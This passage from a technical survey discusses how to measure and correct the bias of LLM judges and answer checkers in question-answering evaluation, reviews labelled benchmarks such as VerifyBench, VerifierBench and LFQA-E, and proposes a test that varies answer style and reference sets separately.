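where $w_k$ is the share of the system's answers written in style $k$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has a more elaborate estimator that also uses a judge's two acceptance rates and allows them to vary between groups of answers.

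### Sampling error

The estimates of $s$ and $f$ come from limited samples, and their errors carry over into the corrected score. With $n$ test answers, $n_1$ labelled correct answers and $n_0$ labelled wrong ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + a^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1} + (1-a)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}\right]$$

PPI++, the last method in Fiedler's comparison, starts with the share of labelled answers that people marked correct, then adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's scores on the test answers and on the labelled ones. If the judge is weak, the multiple is small, so the estimate depends mostly on the human labels.

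The next table shows the approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for these methods on the two invented systems. Each system has 1,000 test answers, and people label a random sample of extra answers.

| Style | Labelled answers | Corrected score | Human labels alone | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | ±7.3 | ±11.1 | ±6.1 |
| Short | 200 | ±4.4 | ±5.5 | ±3.5 |
| Long | 50 | ±16.4 | ±11.1 | ±9.2 |
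| Long | 200 | ±9.0 | ±5.5 | ±4.7 |

For the long answers, the corrected score is less precise than a score based on the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive that, for a judge equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the correction is worthwhile only if that accuracy exceeds about 85%. This threshold rises as the question-answering system's accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

PPI++ is the most precise in every row, but it needs new labels for every system. The simpler correction can use one labelled sample for many systems, but this is safe only if the judge treats their answers alike. A sensible compromise is to label some answers from every system, check whether the rates agree, and share labels only among systems with similar styles.

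### Test sets with human labels

Several research groups have published sets of labelled answers for testing evaluators. Many of the recent sets come from work on training reasoning models, where an evaluator's verdict serves as the reward.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from 41 sources and its answers from 22 models, and at least two people labelled each answer. The main set has 1,000 questions, divided equally among those with numeric, algebraic, multiple-choice and text answers. Each question comes with one correct and one wrong answer. A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 answers on which five language models had split three to two, and 29% of these answers are correct.

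| Evaluator | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| math-verify, a rule-based checker | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

GPT-4o scores 26 points higher than the rule-based checker on the main set but three points lower on the hard one. The checker rejects most answers it cannot parse, which helps its accuracy on the hard set because 71% of the answers there are wrong. Accuracy alone would therefore be misleading for either evaluator.

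The selection of hard cases also affects the scores. When five models split three to two on a case, either two or three of them are right, so their average score must be between 40% and 60%. In the published results they average 60.6%, so some of their verdicts changed on a second run. Qwen3-32B is one of the five, so its 71.8% cannot be fairly compared with the score of a model that was not used in the selection.

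On the main set, GPT-4o correctly graded 87% of answers with several values, compared with 95% of all numerical answers. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject such answers because the values are in a different order from the reference, even though the order doesn't matter.

For another benchmark also called *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model, QwQ-32B, answer 3,989 science and mathematics questions, with responses averaging 4,553 tokens. Evaluators grade either the full response or just the final answer extracted from it. The comparison is useful because the final answer is the same in both, but extraction also removes the reasoning and any corrections the model made along the way.

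Liu and colleagues tested CompassVerifier on 2,817 responses, which also form a public benchmark, VerifierBench. The responses come from 53 models. Of the responses, 39% are correct, 54% are wrong and 7% are invalid, for example because the text breaks off. If invalid responses count as wrong, an evaluator that rejects every response is 61% accurate. The table shows results for two of the subject areas and the average over all four.

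| Evaluator | Knowledge | Mathematics | Average of four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 63.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 66.6% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6% | 69.4% | 79.1% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 95.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on formulas was 67.2%, but its F1 for the label "correct" was only 11. These figures imply that it rightly accepted about seven of the 343 formula answers and misjudged about 112. Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases, as well as open-ended questions and questions with incomplete references, which would have been the best material for studying reference sets.

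Longer answers are harder to label as simply correct or wrong. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) instead had people compare two paragraph-length answers with a reference and choose the more accurate and complete one, or declare a tie. The benchmark has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese. Experts checked the references, which come from exams and top-ranked answers on a Reddit forum.

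New human graders agreed with the labels on 79.9% of comparisons, averaged over the two languages. GPT-5 reached 62.5%, o1-mini 60.9%, GPT-4o 57.5% and ROUGE 52.6%. Models hardly ever declared a tie. GPT-4o, the best of seven models at recognising ties, identified only 9.2% of the human-labelled ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. The most common errors were failing to pick out the key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false material.

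Fan and colleagues chose pairs of similar quality, so 62.5% does not mean that GPT-5 would misjudge more than a third of long answers. The comparisons also don't provide values for $s$ and $f$. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) is closer to an ordinary grading task, with human ratings of 2,079 long answers for correctness and informativeness. It found that style, length and question type all bias automatic scores.

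The table compares these sets with earlier ones. Han and colleagues' set has answers from four models, each prompted with no context, with retrieved passages, or with the passage that contains the answer.

| Test set | Size and labels | What varies | What stays fixed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVOUNA | 24,790 answers, mostly one annotator each | Five systems, two datasets | Questions and references | Whether style or content causes an error |
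| Instruct-QA | 1,200 answers, two annotators and a tie-breaker | Four systems, three datasets | References | The effect of adding references |
| BEM test data | 8,565 pairs, human raters | Three systems | Dataset, answers copied from a passage | Errors on full sentences |
| Swapped-reference test by Lee, Hwang and colleagues | 3,452 questions, four pairings each, labels by construction | Right or wrong reference, four datasets | Full-sentence format, one reference | The effect of style or of several correct answers |
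| Han and colleagues | 1,994 answers, three experts each | Four models, six datasets, three prompts | Scoring scale | How one claim fares in different styles |
| *VerifyBench* (Yan and colleagues) | 3,000 answers, at least two annotators each | Models, 41 sources, answer type | One reference | The effect of adding references |
| *VerifyBench* (Li and colleagues) | 3,989 answers, two annotators and a reviewer | Subject, full or extracted answer | Answering model, one reference | Differences between systems |
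| VerifierBench | 2,817 answers, expert review | 53 models, subject, answer type | Reference for each question | Ordinary error rates, incomplete references |
| *LFQA-E* | 7,323 comparisons, two annotators each | Human or model writers, language, topic | One reference | Acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers |

In most of these sets, answers differ in style only because different systems wrote them. If an evaluator makes more mistakes on a wordy system's answers, the cause could be the wording, the kind of errors that system makes, or the questions on which it gives long answers.

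### A test that separates the two factors

The way to separate them is to keep the claims fixed and vary the style and the reference set independently. Such a test could run as follows:

1. Choose questions whose correct answers are well documented, including some with several correct answers.
2. Collect correct and wrong answers from real systems, reduce each to its bare claim, and have people label the claim.
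3. Rewrite every claim in several styles, such as a bare name, a full sentence, a paragraph with true background, and a hedged sentence. People check that each rewrite makes the same claim and adds nothing false.
4. Grade every version with one reference, then with all surface variants of that reference, and finally with all distinct correct answers and their variants.
5. Record $s$ and $f$ for every combination of style and reference set.

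Each claim needs only one factual label, which applies to all its versions. Testing 200 claims in five styles with three reference sets therefore produces 3,000 verdicts but requires only 200 factual judgments, plus the checks on the rewrites.

The test should include wrong claims in every style. The next table shows why, using containment match and the invented question "Name someone who was US president in 1963." The single reference is "John F. Kennedy", the surface variants add "JFK", and the full set adds "Lyndon B. Johnson" and "LBJ".

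| Candidate | Correct? | One reference | With surface variants | With all distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFK | Yes | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| It was JFK, who took office in 1961. | Yes | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Lyndon B. Johnson | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| It was Lyndon B. Johnson, who took office that November. | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Richard Nixon | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |
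| Richard Nixon, who was vice president before Lyndon B. Johnson. | No | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The full reference set only helps when answers are bare, but with longer answers it also makes the evaluator accept a wrong answer, because the background in that answer mentions another correct answer. Testing different styles with only one reference, or different reference sets with only bare answers, would not reveal this error.

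An answer's label should depend on the facts and stay the same whichever references are used. If "John F. Kennedy" and "Lyndon B. Johnson" are both correct answers to a question, "Lyndon B. Johnson" should be labelled correct even when the only reference is "John F. Kennedy". A judge told to follow the reference strictly should still reject it. This false rejection comes from the incomplete reference set, so the results should list it separately from cases where the judge had the right reference and failed to use it. Questions that ask for a complete list should be tested separately, because using a single reference would change what the question requires. The test answers should include complete lists, lists with an item missing and lists with a wrong item added.

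Testing the same claims in every style also gives more precise comparisons. Suppose an evaluator accepts 95 of 100 correct claims as bare answers and 85 of them as paragraphs. If only ten verdicts change, all from acceptance to rejection, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points. With different claims in each style, it would be about eight.

Anyone who tunes an evaluator's prompt, threshold or extraction rule should keep at least one style and a separate group of questions out of the tuning. Otherwise the test may only show that the evaluator works on the styles it was tuned on. The held-out style can rotate so that each style is held out once.

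### The closest existing studies

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a similar test of answer style, but for rule-based checkers of mathematical answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers using rules that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop or changing a fraction to a decimal. Rejecting such a rewrite is always an error, so the test needed no human graders. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation.

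Xin also made changes that do alter the meaning. One checker allowed an error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the true value was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Reporting only the average acceptance rate of 16% would have hidden this pattern. The acceptance rates do not predict any system's score, because real systems don't produce the rewrites in equal proportions.

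For LLM judges, the nearest equivalent is the 2024 experiment on hedging, which did not vary the references. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested longer reference lists, which helped ChatGPT-3.5 more than the terser FiD. This suggests that style and reference set interact, but the two systems also gave different answers. Neither study tested rewritten answers against different reference sets.

### What to report

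A report on an evaluator should give $s$ and $f$ for every style and reference set, along with the number of answers behind each figure. It can also give the average, with the result for the worst style next to it. An average can hide large differences, as Li, Li and colleagues' results show. When grading full responses, one version of xVerify accepted 85% of correct answers overall, but 94% in chemistry and only 54% in mathematics. Its overall accuracy was 91%, and its accuracy in mathematics was still 83% because it rejected nearly all the wrong answers there.

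When an evaluator is tested on several answer styles, its lowest score is low partly by chance. If it truly accepts 90% of correct answers in each of five styles, and each estimate rests on 100 separate answers, the lowest of the five estimates will average about 86.5%. Testing new answers in the lowest-scoring style would show how much of the shortfall is real.

Results should list missing verdicts in a separate column from wrong ones. One of Xin's checkers crashed or timed out on 13% of the rewrites and was right on all the others, so it needs a different fix from a checker that returns a verdict on every answer but rejects too many. Li, Li and colleagues found that several reasoning models returned no valid verdict at all when limited to eight tokens of output.

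Rankings deserve a separate check, since comparing systems is often the purpose of a benchmark. The report can list which pairs of systems the evaluator puts in the opposite order from the human graders, and whether the order changes with a different reference set. There is also a quick way to see whether a difference in strictness is large enough to matter. If two systems are equally accurate and the evaluator accepts equal shares of their wrong answers, the false gap between their scores is

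$$m_1 - m_2 = a\,(s_1 - s_2)$$

If systems answer about 80% of questions correctly, a six-point difference in $s$ produces a false gap of nearly five points. A benchmark with that difference cannot reliably show that one system is three points better than another.

Fiedler recommends that reports of corrected scores state which labelled answers the correction used, whether systems shared the correction, and how well the judge separated correct from wrong answers for each system. If $s - f$ is small or differs clearly between systems, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.
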